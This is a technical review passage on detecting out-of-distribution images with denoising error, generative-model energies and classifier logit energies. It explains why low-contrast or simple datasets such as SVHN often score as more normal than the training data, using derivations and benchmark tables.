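$$\text{OOD error}-\text{ID error}=(R_{\text{OOD}}-R_{\text{ID}})+M .$$

The mismatch $M$ is the penalty for using the wrong denoiser. It is never negative, but $R_{\text{OOD}}-R_{\text{ID}}$ can have either sign. The average error is therefore lower on OOD images than on ID images exactly when OOD images are easier to denoise by more than the mismatch, that is, when $R_{\text{ID}}-R_{\text{OOD}}>M$.

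The four OOD sets from the worked examples split as follows:

| OOD images | $R_{\text{OOD}}-R_{\text{ID}}$ | $M$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, variance 0.25 | −0.3000 | 0.1125 | −0.1875 |
| One pixel, variance 4 | 0.3000 | 0.4500 | 0.7500 |
| Two directions, swapped | 0.0000 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Two directions, smoother | −0.1458 | 0.0708 | −0.0750 |

In these examples, the images have no content and the mismatch comes entirely from differences in variance, so a large mismatch does not show that the model detects unfamiliar content.

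*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) similarly splits the likelihood of a generative model into a mismatch term that always counts against OOD images and an entropy term that can favour them. Entropy measures how unpredictable the images are, so it has the same role as difficulty of denoising. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an experiment that raised the entropy of OOD images by adding noise. The AUROC was low for very faint noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01.

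### The test on SVHN

Javid and colleagues measured both parts of the gap on the two pairs with the strongest inversion, which have CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD. They used a third denoiser, trained on SVHN, to stand in for $f_{\text{OOD}}$. They used its error on SVHN as $R_{\text{OOD}}$ and computed the mismatch as the squared difference between its outputs and those of a CIFAR denoiser on the same noisy SVHN images.

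SVHN was easier to denoise than either CIFAR dataset, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of this advantage, depending on the pair and the noise level. The average error therefore stayed lower on SVHN than on ID images. The identity is exact only for the best possible denoisers, which trained networks approximate. But the measured parts added up to within 1.3% of the observed gap at the milder noise levels and within 8.3% at all levels, so the approximation is good enough for this purpose.

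The test explains the inversion by the fact that SVHN is easier to denoise, but it doesn't show why, because the measurement combines the effects of differences in contrast, smoothness and complexity.

Exchanging the roles of the two datasets reverses the sign of $R_{\text{OOD}}-R_{\text{ID}}$ but leaves a non-negative mismatch in both directions. The two gaps therefore add up to the two mismatches, and ease of denoising cancels. This is a reason to compare results in both directions, as with the sums of AUROCs for earlier methods. The AUROCs of plain denoising error from Javid and colleagues are:

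| Pair | First as ID | Second as ID | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.148 | 0.993 | 1.141 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.122 | 0.994 | 1.116 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.524 | 1.125 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.558 | 1.000 | 1.558 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.697 | 1.690 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.827 | 1.823 |

For the pairs without CelebA, reconstruction error ranks images almost the same way whichever dataset the model was trained on. The 0.993 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 therefore largely reflects the same ranking that gives 0.148 when the two datasets swap roles. The pairs with CelebA are much better evidence that reconstruction error detects out-of-distribution images, because training on faces changes the ranking substantially.

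The identity describes average errors, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A positive mismatch may only stretch the scale of the scores without changing which image scores higher. In the single-pixel example, the mismatch is positive in both directions, but both denoisers rank pixels by $x^2$, so the AUROCs for the two directions, 0.295 and 0.705, add up to 1.

When the effects of easy denoising and mismatch nearly cancel, ID and OOD errors should overlap instead of inverting. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, a diffusion model's pixel-level errors had very similar distributions for ID and OOD images.

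### Two sheets with a gap between them

Inversion can also occur when the variance within each group of images is the same. Javid and colleagues construct an example in which the ID images lie on two parallel sheets and the OOD images lie on the plane halfway between them. Images vary equally within all three, so the groups differ only in their position along the axis perpendicular to the sheets, where ID images are at $+m$ or $-m$ and OOD images are at 0.

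Given a noisy position $y$, the best ID denoiser predicts $m\tanh(my/b^2)$, an average of the two sheets weighted by how likely each one is. Under heavy noise, it cannot determine which sheet an image came from, so it predicts a point near the middle. This is wrong for every ID image and almost right for every OOD image. Under mild noise, the denoiser places ID images on the correct sheet, but it also moves OOD images to one of the sheets. With $m=1$, the formula gives these average errors across the gap:

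| Noise standard deviation | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The order is correct only at the lowest of the three noise levels. Real datasets could behave similarly if they form clusters, such as bright daytime scenes and dark night scenes, and the OOD images fall between the clusters.

Total variance still affects reconstruction error in this example. The ID images have extra variance of $m^2$ across the gap, and in the heavy-noise limit this difference gives them higher error than the OOD images, which is the wrong order. Under mild noise, the best denoiser recovers the correct order because it also uses the fact that ID images lie away from the middle. A linear denoiser with the same mean and variances would keep the wrong order at every noise level, because the OOD images have no variance across the gap.

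Javid and colleagues also calculated AUROCs for mixtures of two and four Gaussian clusters in 16 dimensions, with OOD samples centred between the clusters. With four clusters, moving the clusters further apart restored the correct order. Letting each cluster vary in more directions lowered the AUROC from about 0.61 to 0.30. The OOD samples did not gain the same variation, so they became relatively easier to denoise.

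### From linear denoisers to trained networks

A linear denoiser learns only the mean and covariance of its training data. The covariance consists of the variance of each pixel and the correlation between each pair of pixels. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) derives this from the training loss, where the images appear only in linear and quadratic terms. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) gives an example of two sets of points in the plane with the same mean and covariance, one forming two clusters and the other three. A diffusion model with a linear denoiser generates the same distribution when trained on either set. By the same reasoning, a linear denoiser has the same average error on any two OOD sets with equal mean and covariance, whatever their images show.

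Trained networks are nearly linear under heavy noise. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, compared the Gaussian formula with three networks, one trained on CIFAR-10, one on human faces and one on animal faces. Above a noise standard deviation of 1.08, the formula accounted for more than 99% of the correction that the networks applied to a noisy input. This is because when the noise is much larger than the spread of the training images, almost any of them could have produced the noisy copy, and the best guess of the clean image depends only on their mean and covariance.

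This result is limited evidence about OOD detection for two reasons. First, Wang and Vastola tested the networks on points drawn from pure noise, where most of the correction removes that noise, so 99% agreement is easier to reach. Second, and more importantly, the plain denoising error that Javid and colleagues tested uses noise with standard deviations of roughly 0.05 to 0.5, all below 1.08. In that range, the Gaussian formula describes the networks less accurately and can even predict the wrong order, as the two-sheet example shows. The strong inversion on SVHN occurs in the same range, so the linear case alone cannot explain it.

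In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) examined what a denoising network does to an individual image. Around any noisy image, their denoisers also shrink the strengths of a set of patterns, but the patterns and the shrinkage factors change from image to image. For a network trained on 100,000 CelebA faces, the patterns, which they call geometry-adaptive harmonic bases, were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth regions.

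For a given set of patterns, the error in each direction has the same form as before, $(1-\lambda_k)^2x_k^2+\lambda_k^2b^2$, with the shrinkage factor $\lambda_k$ in place of $J$. In the ideal case, in which the factors suit the individual clean image, the total error becomes

$$\sum_k\frac{b^2x_k^2}{x_k^2+b^2}.$$

This sum depends strongly on how an image spreads its variance over the patterns. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the squared strengths add up to 16. The error is 0.94 if one pattern holds all 16, but 8 if sixteen patterns hold 1 each. An image is therefore easy to denoise if a few patterns describe it well, even if its contrast is high.

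How easily an image can be denoised thus depends on more than its variance and power spectrum. Even at equal contrast, a digit with clean edges on a plain wall can be represented with fewer contour-following waves than a patch of grass. This could plausibly explain the low errors on SVHN, but Kadkhodaie and colleagues did not test house numbers.

Their other experiments show that part of this preference comes from the network rather than the training images. They trained a denoiser on pictures of discs that varied in only five ways, such as position and size. The ideal denoiser needs only five patterns, but the network also kept extra waves along the contour and in the background. They then applied the same random shuffle to the pixels of every face. This leaves each image's variance unchanged, and the best possible denoiser would have the same error as before because it could undo the shuffle.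 The trained network did much worse on the shuffled faces. Networks of this type are therefore good at smooth regions and contours whatever images they were trained on, which helps explain how a model trained on faces can produce plausible restorations of house numbers.

The derivations show that squared error depends on variance and the spectrum for Gaussian data at every noise level, and on total variance for much more general data under heavy noise. They do not cover perceptual distances such as LPIPS, or give the size of the effect for a trained network under mild noise, where low contrast, smoothness and simple contours all lower the error. Separating these influences requires changing one property of the images at a time and scoring them again with the same network.

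## Energies learned by generative models

A generative model that assigns a probability density $p(x)$ to every image provides an alternative to reconstruction error. Its density energy is

$$E(x)=-\log p(x)+C .$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every image, so it cancels in the difference $E(x_1)-E(x_2)=\log p(x_2)-\log p(x_1)$ and affects neither the ranking of the images nor the AUROC. Most energy models leave it unknown, because computing it requires an integral over all possible images. It only matters when someone compares energies from two different models. Many papers report the log-likelihood, $\log p(x)$, instead of the energy, and a high likelihood corresponds to a low energy.

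### The Gaussian case

Suppose again that the ID pixels are independent and normally distributed with variance $s^2$, and measure them from the training mean. The energy is then $\lVert x\rVert^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. With $s^2=1$ and the constant left out, the average energies are:

| Test images | Variance | Average energy |
|---|---|---|
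| OOD, low contrast | 0.25 | 384 |
| ID | 1 | 1,536 |
| OOD, high contrast | 4 | 6,144 |

Reconstruction error ranks the images in the same order and has the same AUROC, because both scores depend only on $\lVert x\rVert^2$ in this example. The energies of ID images have a standard deviation of only 39, so even a small difference in contrast has a large effect on the AUROC. OOD images with 10% less variance have an average energy of 1,382, and the AUROC against them is about 0.002. Real inversions are milder because neighbouring pixels are correlated and contrast varies between photographs. Still, a model that has learned the exact density of its training data can be an almost perfectly inverted detector. A uniform image of average grey has the lowest energy, although the ID distribution would practically never produce one.

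With correlated pixels, the energy is a sum over coarse and fine directions, $\sum_k x_k^2/(2L_k)$, where $L_k$ is the ID variance in direction $k$. The weight $1/(2L_k)$ replaces the reconstruction weight $\left(b^2/(L_k+b^2)\right)^2$. For a noise variance of $b^2=0.1$, the two compare as follows:

| Direction | ID variance | Weight in reconstruction error | Weight in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
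| Coarse | 1 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.826 | 50 |
| Fine | 0.0001 | 0.998 | 5,000 |

Both weights rise a hundredfold from coarse to medium. From medium to fine, the energy weight rises another hundredfold, while the reconstruction weight hardly changes because it cannot exceed 1. Energy therefore depends much more on the finest detail. This can reverse under very mild noise. For any two directions, reconstruction error gives relatively more weight to the finer one than energy does if the noise variance is below the geometric mean of their ID variances.

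On average, every direction contributes ½ to the energy of an ID image, regardless of how much the images vary in it. The few coarse directions that carry the layout of a scene therefore contribute much less in total than the thousands of fine ones. Suppose 100 of the 3,072 directions are coarse, and a set of OOD images has twice the ID variance in those and 10% less in the rest. The coarse directions add 50 to the average energy and the fine ones subtract 149, so the OOD images have lower average energy than the ID images and are rated more normal.

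Energy and reconstruction error are also linked exactly, without any Gaussian assumption. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, derive how the energy of a noisy image changes with the noise level. Let $R(x,t)$ be the squared error of the best possible denoiser on image $x$ at noise variance $t$, summed over pixels and averaged over the noise. Integrating their formula over all noise levels gives

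$$E(x_1)-E(x_2)=\frac12\int_0^\infty\frac{R(x_1,t)-R(x_2,t)}{t^2}\,dt .$$

In the Gaussian case, the weight of a direction becomes $\frac12\int_0^\infty (L_k+t)^{-2}\,dt=1/(2L_k)$, which matches its weight in the Gaussian energy. An ideal density energy is thus a sum of reconstruction errors over all noise levels, giving mild noise the most weight, so agreement between the two scores is not independent confirmation. The energy can still be better than the reconstruction error at one badly chosen noise level. In the example of two parallel sheets of ID images, the density halfway between the sheets is zero, so the energy there is infinite and flags the OOD images that reconstruction error accepts under heavy noise.

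### The likelihood result on SVHN

Doubts about density energies as detectors go back largely to the experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues. Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow converts an image into a code of the same size through reversible steps, and training makes the codes follow a Gaussian distribution. The log-likelihood is the log-density of the code plus a volume term, which measures how much the network stretches the space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues report the result in bits per dimension, which is the energy in bits divided by the number of pixel values. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the averages were:

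| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| Uniform mid-grey | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The gap between the two test sets is about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so a few outliers don't explain it. The same inversion appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in a VAE, which is based on an autoencoder with a random code. It also appeared in Glow models trained on CelebA or ImageNet and tested on SVHN. But a model trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not help either, because the gap was present throughout training.

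To explain the inversion, Nalisnick and colleagues compared the average log-likelihoods of an OOD distribution $q$ and the ID distribution $p^*$. They assumed that both have the same mean image $x_0$ and replaced $\log p$ with its second-order expansion around $x_0$. The first-order terms vanish because the means are equal, which leaves

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p]-\mathbb E_{p^*}[\log p]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\},$$

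where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $\log p$ at $x_0$, and $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances. If the log-density has a peak at $x_0$, it curves downwards in every direction. Data that vary less around the peak then have a higher average likelihood.

They evaluated this for a simplified Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. CIFAR-10's measured variance exceeds SVHN's by 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 in the three colour channels, so the difference becomes

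$$\frac{12.3\,a_1^2+6.5\,a_2^2+14.5\,a_3^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the code and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ depend only on the network's weights. No term can be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the training finds. The simplified Glow did show the inversion. This matters because, in the original Glow, the density of the code was slightly lower for SVHN and the volume term alone reversed the order. The simplified model rules out the volume term as a necessary cause.

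The derivation is weaker evidence than its agreement with the experiment suggests, because it shows that variance could cause the inversion but not that it does so in a trained flow. Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion crude, and it is accurate only near the mean image, which most photographs do not resemble. The derivation also ignores correlations between pixels and the way each layer's shifts depend on the input. These simplifications reduce the flow to a linear network with a Gaussian code, which is the Gaussian case again.

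Their greying experiment is more direct, because moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood while leaving every object in place. But it does not separate contrast from complexity, because a low-contrast image uses fewer distinct pixel values and usually compresses better. Later proposals subtract a measure of complexity from the score, or flag unusually low energies as well as high ones.

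### How networks learn an energy

An energy-based model is a network with a single output, $E(x)$, which defines the density $p(x)=e^{-E(x)}/Z$. Unlike a flow, it does not need reversible steps, so almost any architecture works. Training is difficult because it depends on the normalising constant $Z$, which cannot be computed.

Contrastive training avoids computing $Z$ by lowering the energy of training images and raising the energy of samples from the model. Sampling starts from noise or an earlier sample and repeatedly takes a small step toward lower energy, adding a little noise each time. Exact samples would need extremely long runs, so in practice the runs are short, which biases the training.

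Score matching learns the gradient of the energy rather than its value. For a noisy image $y$ with noise variance $t$, the gradient is $(y-\hat x)/t$, where $\hat x$ is the best denoised image, so learning the gradient is equivalent to learning to denoise. But the gradient determines the energy only where there are training data. If the images form separate clusters, the energy of each cluster can be off by a different constant, and images from different clusters can be ranked wrongly. Guth and colleagues demonstrate this failure on a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions.

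Dual score matching addresses this problem by also training the network to predict how the energy changes with the noise variance. Clusters merge under enough noise, so this second target determines their relative energies. The trained network computes the energies of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while computing them with an ordinary denoiser takes more than three hours. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

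*Equilibrium Matching* (Wang and Du, 2025) trains a network to predict $(\varepsilon-x)\,c(\gamma)$ from a mixture of an image $x$ and noise $\varepsilon$, $x_\gamma=\gamma x+(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. The factor $c$ falls to zero as the mixture approaches the clean image. The network does not receive $\gamma$, so it learns a single vector field for all noise levels, which ideally vanishes at real images. To generate an image, the method starts from noise and moves downhill, against the field. In the version with an explicit energy, the field is the gradient of a scalar output, which serves as the energy score. The designer's choice of $c$ partly determines this gradient, so the output is not strictly a density energy.

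Some models define the energy as an error. In *Annealed Langevin Posterior Sampling (ALPS)*, a method for restoring damaged images, Chand and Jacob (2026) use half the squared distance between an image and a network's output for it. They train the network so that the slope of this energy, rather than the network's output, gives the best denoising step. For a single Gaussian pixel with variance $L$, dividing this energy by the noise variance $b^2$ gives $x^2/(2(L+b^2))$, the density energy of the noisy pixel. An energy can therefore have the form of a reconstruction error but weight directions differently from an ordinary denoiser's error.

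A normalised autoencoder uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the energy and trains it contrastively. The main weakness of ordinary autoencoders is that they reconstruct some images well even though those images are unlike the training data, and contrastive training raises the error on such images. In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the energy is the sum of squared prediction errors after the activities have settled. In the simplest case, a hidden activity $z$ predicts a pixel $x$ as $wz$, and the energy is $(x-wz)^2/(2\sigma^2)+z^2/2$. Minimising over $z$ gives $x^2/(2(w^2+\sigma^2))$, which is the Gaussian energy with $w^2+\sigma^2$ as the pixel's variance. A normalised autoencoder that fitted Gaussian data perfectly would have the same energy, so neither construction removes the dependence on contrast by itself.

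### What an accurate energy responds to

The results of Guth and colleagues suggest that better training would not remove the inversion. They used dual score matching to train networks on 64 by 64 greyscale ImageNet photographs, then scored the 50,000 test images. To check reliability, they trained two networks on separate halves of the data. With 100,000 training images each, the two networks assigned nearly the same log-probability to every image. The energies are therefore not specific to one training set, although both networks could share a bias from their common architecture.

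Guth and colleagues then changed the brightness and contrast of example photographs. Brightness had little effect on log-probability, while higher contrast lowered it. The Gaussian case predicts both results, because changing brightness moves an image along the coarsest direction, which has a small weight, while changing contrast rescales every direction. A uniform grey image had a higher log-probability than any of the example photographs, and uniform noise had a lower one.

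The content of the photographs had a similar effect. The most probable ones showed a small object on a blank, often white background, and the least probable ones were full of dense texture. A simple measure of sparsity, which is low when a few wavelet coefficients describe most of the image, accounted for much of this variation. A correct density should produce this pattern. An image's energy in bits is the length of its shortest possible code under the model, so an accurate energy measures complexity relative to the training data.

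Log-probabilities of ordinary photographs ranged over 34.4 decibels per pixel, where 10 decibels is a factor of ten. Under a Gaussian model of images this size, their standard deviation would be about 0.05 decibels per pixel. A new kind of image can therefore have an energy well inside the ID range because its background is plain. Guth and colleagues studied the density itself, not its use as a detector, but this wide range limits how well any threshold on the energy can detect OOD images.

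### Energy-based models on the usual benchmarks

Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, compared a flow with energies from three training methods: contrastive sampling, a form of score matching, and VERA, which replaces the sampling with a second network that generates images. Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, with ID images as the positives. For test sets of equal size, chance is 50 and a complete inversion is about 31. With CIFAR-10 as ID, they obtained:

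| Model | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 31.6 | 74.7 | 58.3 | 50.2 |
| Contrastive sampling | 60.7 | 43.9 | 50.5 | 76.2 |
| Score matching | 45.8 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 48.8 |
| VERA | 37.3 | 74.0 | 56.0 | 46.3 |

No method is best on every dataset. Contrastive training appears to correct the inversion on SVHN, but its result there has a spread of ±24.6, and the same models do worse than chance on CelebA. Across all image and tabular datasets, the average change relative to the flow was +11.9% for contrastive sampling, +4.3% for VERA and −4.3% for score matching. Elflein and colleagues conclude that energy-based models have no consistent advantage.

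Elflein and colleagues also tested whether the energies respond to smoothness. They averaged the pixels of random noise images over blocks of increasing size and found that models trained without class labels gave smoother images a higher likelihood. Averaging keeps the mean constant but reduces the variance. With independent pixels, averaging over 2 by 2 blocks leaves a quarter of the original variance, and averaging over 16 by 16 blocks leaves 1/256. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a preference for smooth images from a preference for low contrast, although Elflein and colleagues say that averaging isolates the effect of smoothness from other image statistics.

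Detection improved most when the energy model received features from a trained classifier instead of pixels. With CIFAR-10 as ID, scores on natural images rose by about 50% for all three methods, and contrastive training reached 97.4 on SVHN. The features depend on class labels, so this is no longer a model of the images alone. The approach also failed when Elflein and colleagues left SVHN's pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of normalising them. The score was 30.7, which means the ranking was inverted. These images have extreme brightness and contrast, which a camera with a software fault could produce.

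### Equilibrium Matching as a detector

Wang and Du report that, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the explicit energy from Equilibrium Matching has an AUROC of 0.55 on SVHN, 0.49 on textures and 1.00 on constant images, which have the same value at every pixel. The average is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for IGEBM, an earlier contrastively trained model, but the advantage comes entirely from the constant images. On SVHN and textures alone, Equilibrium Matching averages 0.52 and IGEBM 0.56. Constant images have no variance, so flagging any image with unusually low variance would also score about 1.00 on them. Wang and Du do not describe any control for variance or complexity with these results.

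Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara (2026), in *Give Me a Brake!*, could not reproduce the 1.00, and note that Wang and Du do not specify how they made the constant images. They also address a limitation of the explicit energy. Because the network is not given the noise level, its ideal field averages over all the levels that could have produced an image. This average can circulate around a point, which the slope of an energy cannot do. Their conformal variant multiplies the slope by a learned positive factor, the gain, which lets it represent part of the circulation. In a closely related setting with added Gaussian noise, the ideal gain is an estimate of the noise variance in the input.

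They tested the energy and the gain as scores, again with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Each image in the last set in the table, blends, is the pixel-by-pixel average of two CIFAR-10 test images.

| Score and network | SVHN | Textures | Constant | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original energy, U-Net | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Conformal energy, U-Net | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
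| Conformal gain, U-Net | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Conformal gain, transformer | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Both energies are near chance on average and inverted on constant images and faces. The gain looks much better with a U-Net, the usual architecture for denoisers, with an average AUROC of 0.85 on the three sets that Wang and Du used. With a transformer, its AUROC on SVHN drops from 0.76 to 0.40. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the drop. Querol and colleagues report no control for variance or complexity. Such a control would be particularly useful for the gain because it estimates the noise level, which makes it a low-level image statistic by design.

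The energies in this table do not simply rise with contrast. Constant images, which have no contrast, tend to have lower energies than ordinary images. Blends of two images have higher energies than ordinary images, even though averaging usually lowers the contrast. Blends could score high because they contain two overlaid pictures, or because the model assigns high energy to images with moderately low contrast. Restoring the blends to the contrast of the originals before scoring them would separate these explanations.

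Querol and colleagues also continued sampling for longer than usual. On ImageNet, the samples slowed down around the median energy of real validation images, then passed below it. The longer sampling also made the pictures worse. This suggests that real images are not minima of the learned energy, and that lowering the energy far enough produces unrealistic images that an energy threshold would accept.

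Wang and Du prove that the ideal field is zero at every training image, which seems to contradict this, but their proof assumes a finite training set and a network that fits it perfectly. For data that follow a continuous Gaussian distribution, Querol and colleagues show that the ideal field is non-zero at almost every data point and points away from the mean. The corresponding energy rises with distance from the mean image, so in this simple case even a perfectly trained Equilibrium Matching model would rank images by contrast. The continuous case is closer to what a detector faces, because a detector has to score new images.

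### A transformer energy compared with denoising residuals

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026), which compares an energy directly with denoising error. The model is a large transformer trained contrastively on compressed ImageNet images, with 40 sampling steps per training step. To detect out-of-distribution images, the network computes the energy in one pass without a class label.

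The baselines are three generators that also learned from ImageNet: DiT, a diffusion model, and two versions of SiT, a closely related model. Lee and colleagues added noise to each compressed image at one fixed level, ran the generator once and took the squared error of its prediction. At a fixed noise level, this residual ranks images in the same way as reconstruction error. The AUROCs, with ImageNet validation images as ID, were:

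| OOD set | Energy | DiT residual | SiT residual | SiT residual, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.904 | 0.777 | 0.733 | 0.780 |
| Textures | 0.687 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.438 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.636 | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.481 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| **Average** | **0.717** | **0.598** | **0.573** | **0.549** |

The energy performs best on three of the four sets and does not fall below chance on any. On textures, it reaches 0.687, while the residuals fall below chance. However, the baselines are weak versions of the reconstruction approach. They use one noise level, one draw of noise and squared error, whereas DDPM-OOD combines many noise levels with a perceptual distance. The comparison shows that this energy beats a denoising score that takes similarly little compute, but not that it beats the best one.

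During training, Lee and colleagues aligned the energy model's internal features with those of DINOv2, a vision model trained on a much larger image collection, so the improvement might have come from DINOv2 rather than from the energy. They controlled for this with a version of SiT also aligned with DINOv2, whose residual did no better on average than that of the plain SiT. They conclude that alignment alone does not explain the gap.

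The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. A residual measures how well a network predicts noise, and better internal features don't necessarily change it much. The energy is computed directly from those features, so alignment could affect it much more. The experiment did not test an energy model trained without alignment. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller one, but they report only the quality of its generated images.

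They report no control for variance or complexity either. ImageNet images, close-ups of plants and animals, textures and scenes probably differ in how much fine detail they have, and an accurate density energy responds strongly to fine detail. Scoring the same images by contrast and by compressed file size would show how much of the 0.717 requires a trained model.

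## The energy score computed from a classifier's outputs

An ordinary image classifier also provides an energy, although its training never required it to model images. For each image, a classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ numbers $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, called logits. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities by dividing each $e^{f_i}$ by the sum of all of them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the negative logarithm of that sum as a detector:

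$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}.$$

The largest logit dominates this logit energy. With logits 4, 1 and 0, the energy is −4.07, slightly below −4, the negative of the largest logit. An image with a large logit for any class therefore has low energy and is classified as in-distribution (ID).

A density energy estimates how probable an image is, but classifier training determines only the differences between an image's logits. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give the same class probabilities and training loss as logits of 4, 1 and 0, but the energies are −14.07 and −4.07. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits, with a different constant for each image, could therefore change how the energies rank the images without changing any prediction.

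Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of ID images, because it raises the logit of the correct class. This is right for images that the classifier already labels correctly. If a training step acted directly on the logits, its changes would add up to zero, but the correct logit would rise and count most in the sum used to compute the energy. The argument does not cover unfamiliar images, whose energy could be lower still. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes also have systematically larger logits than others, so the energy depends partly on which class an image resembles. It corrects for this by subtracting the average ID logit of each class before computing the energy.

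### Energy compared with softmax confidence

The usual baseline flags an image if its highest softmax probability is low. The logarithm of this probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. With logits 4, 1 and 0, the sum is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, so the probability is 0.94. ID images tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the two differences partly cancel in the softmax score. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image have softmax confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies of −11.19 and −7.11 are much easier to tell apart.

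Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on auxiliary OOD images to widen the gap. They added this penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\max\bigl(0,E(x_{\text{in}})-m_{\text{in}}\bigr)^2+\max\bigl(0,m_{\text{out}}-E(x_{\text{out}})\bigr)^2 .$$

The penalty pushes ID energies below $m_{\text{in}}$ and auxiliary OOD energies above $m_{\text{out}}$, so $m_{\text{in}}$ should be lower than $m_{\text{out}}$. The paper's candidate values appear to be swapped, since they would leave a range of energies in which neither group incurs a penalty. The auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, with those also in CIFAR removed.

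With CIFAR-10 as ID, the AUROCs were:

| OOD set | Softmax confidence | Energy | Energy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.994 |
| Textures | 0.885 | 0.852 | 0.986 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.975 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.993 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.994 |
| **Average** | **0.909** | **0.919** | **0.989** |

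Without fine-tuning, energy improved the average AUROC by only 0.01 and was worse on SVHN and textures. The improvement was larger at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, where the detector also accepted 51% of OOD images with softmax confidence, 33% with energy and 3% with energy after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, energy raised the average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.796, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.885.

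Liu and colleagues compared their score with JEM, a classifier that is also trained to model the images. JEM's likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.67 on SVHN, against 0.91 for the energy of an ordinary classifier. The networks were not identical, but the result does not suggest that the logit energy works because it approximates a density.

### How contrast can enter

If a classifier has no bias terms, the constants that layers add to their outputs, then contrast changes its logit energy by an exact rule. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) prove in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* that multiplying the image by a positive number $c$ multiplies every logit of such a network by $c$. Without biases, a linear or convolutional layer only forms weighted sums of its inputs, so $c$ factors out. Pooling and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also preserve the factor.

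Measure pixel values from average grey, so that multiplying by $c$ changes only the contrast of an image whose mean is average grey. For the example with three classes, this gives:

| Contrast | Logits | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Half | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.74 | −2.31 |
| Original | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | −4.07 |
| Double | 8, 2, 0 | 1.00 | −8.00 |

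Low contrast makes the image look more OOD under the classifier's energy score, but less OOD under the Gaussian density energy. It also makes the image look more OOD under softmax confidence, so switching to that score does not remove the dependence on contrast. Lower contrast is guaranteed to raise the classifier's energy if the average logit is zero or positive, but can reduce it if all logits are negative.

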